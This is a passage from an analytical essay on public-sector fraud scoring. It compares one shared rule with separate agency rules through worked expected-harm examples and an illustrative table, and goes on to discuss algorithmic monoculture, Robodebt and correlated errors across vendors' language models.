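The four cases suggest comparing arrangements by how long faults last as well as how many agencies they affect. Suppose a government has 20 agencies, and any rule for using a fraud score has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. Under one shared rule, there is a 20% chance that all 20 agencies have the flaw and an 80% chance that none do. If each agency independently writes its own rule, the chance that at least one rule is flawed is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

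The expected number of affected agencies is four in both cases, even though that 99% makes separate rules look worse. The shared rule has a 20% chance of affecting all 20 agencies, while separate rules give each agency its own 20% chance. If every fault does the same harm per month and lasts equally long, the expected harm is equal too. But a fault in the shared rule affects all 20 agencies at once, while under separate rules the chance that nine or more are affected is only about 1%. A government that fears a disaster on Robodebt's scale may prefer separate rules for that reason alone.

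Expected harm differs when faults last longer under one arrangement than the other. A fault's duration is the time taken to notice it plus the time taken to repair it. The table multiplies this duration by four, the number of agencies expected to have a fault. The times are invented, with one set favouring central coordination and the other favouring agency-level experimentation.

| | One shared rule | Twenty separate rules |
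|---|---|---|
| **Times that favour the shared rule** | | |
| Months to notice | 3 | 10 |
| Months to repair | 1 | 2 |
| Expected agency-months of harm | 16 | 48 |
| **Times that favour separate rules** | | |
| Months to notice | 6 | 4 |
| Months to repair | 18 | 2 |
| Expected agency-months of harm | 96 | 24 |

In the first set, a centre collects appeals from all 20 agencies in one form, so it soon spots a rare fault and can correct the rule for everyone with one instruction. Agencies on their own see too few cases to notice the pattern. In the second set, nobody has a different rule to compare with, and the centre defends its rule for a year and a half after the first complaints. An agency that wrote its own rule has less at stake and can change it in two months.

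Robodebt resembles the second set. It lasted about 38 months from its full launch, so separate schemes would have done as much expected harm only if their faults had lasted that long. The comparison is loose because Robodebt was one department's programme, not a rule for many agencies. Oregon took six weeks, which shows how fast an agency can act when it wants to, though its tool had already been in use for four years.

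The chance of a flaw may also differ between a shared rule and separate ones. If better experts at the centre halved it to 10%, faults in the shared rule could last twice as long before its expected harm matched that of separate rules. If twenty teams copied the same template, their flaws would not be independent, and spreading the risk would help less.

### Different rules, same model

Separate rules protect agencies from each other's mistakes only if the mistakes come from the rules. Safeguards act on a score after the model has produced it, so if 20 agencies buy the same fraud model and it misreads seasonal earnings, all 20 receive wrong scores for seasonal workers, whether their officers must write down a reason, consult a second reader or do neither. If the model has a 20% chance of such a fault, the government again faces a 20% chance that every agency receives wrong scores at once.

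Different safeguards still help, for the reason Landau gave, but they only partly limit the harm. If each agency's safeguards have an independent 50% chance of preventing harm from the wrong scores, a faulty model would still harm claimants in ten of the 20 agencies on average.

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations relying on the same model or scoring method. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) sums up the 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that began this research. A shared scoring rule can seem best to each organisation but leave society worse off than less consistent, independent judgments would, because the organisations all make mistakes on the same cases.

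When agencies all use the same tool, its mistakes concentrate on the same people. Suppose an honest person claims three benefits, and each agency's tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants. With one shared tool that judges the person the same way each time, there is a 4% chance that all three payments stop together. With three tools that make errors independently, the chance that at least one payment stops rises to about 12%, but the chance that all three stop falls below 0.01%. The average number of wrong flags is the same in both cases. Going without one payment for several weeks is hard, but a person who loses all three could also lose their home.

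A government can buy different models without accepting worse ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites work showing that a task can have many equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. A government could therefore use two fraud-detection models of similar quality and investigate the cases where they disagree.

Large language models from different vendors may be less independent than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors that moved together perfectly. Possible reasons include overlapping training data from the public internet, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture. The OpenAI model, GPT-4o, is now several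 generations old, and forecasting differs from judging benefit claims, so the results point to a risk of shared errors in fraud scores but don't estimate its size.

Monoculture is also hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of it can almost disappear depending on how analysts define independence and which models and questions they include. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent and all questions were equally hard, they would agree 82% of the time, so 90% agreement looks like evidence of monoculture. But if both models always get the easiest 80% of questions right and guess on the rest, they would agree 90% of the time even if their guesses were independent.

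An agency choosing a second model to check its first can test both on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. If each model is wrong on 50 claims and the errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on only two or three of the same claims. If they are both wrong on 30, the second model can expose at most 20 of the first one's 50 mistakes. The shared errors may come from similar training or from claims that are hard for any model, but the claimants are wrongly flagged in either case.
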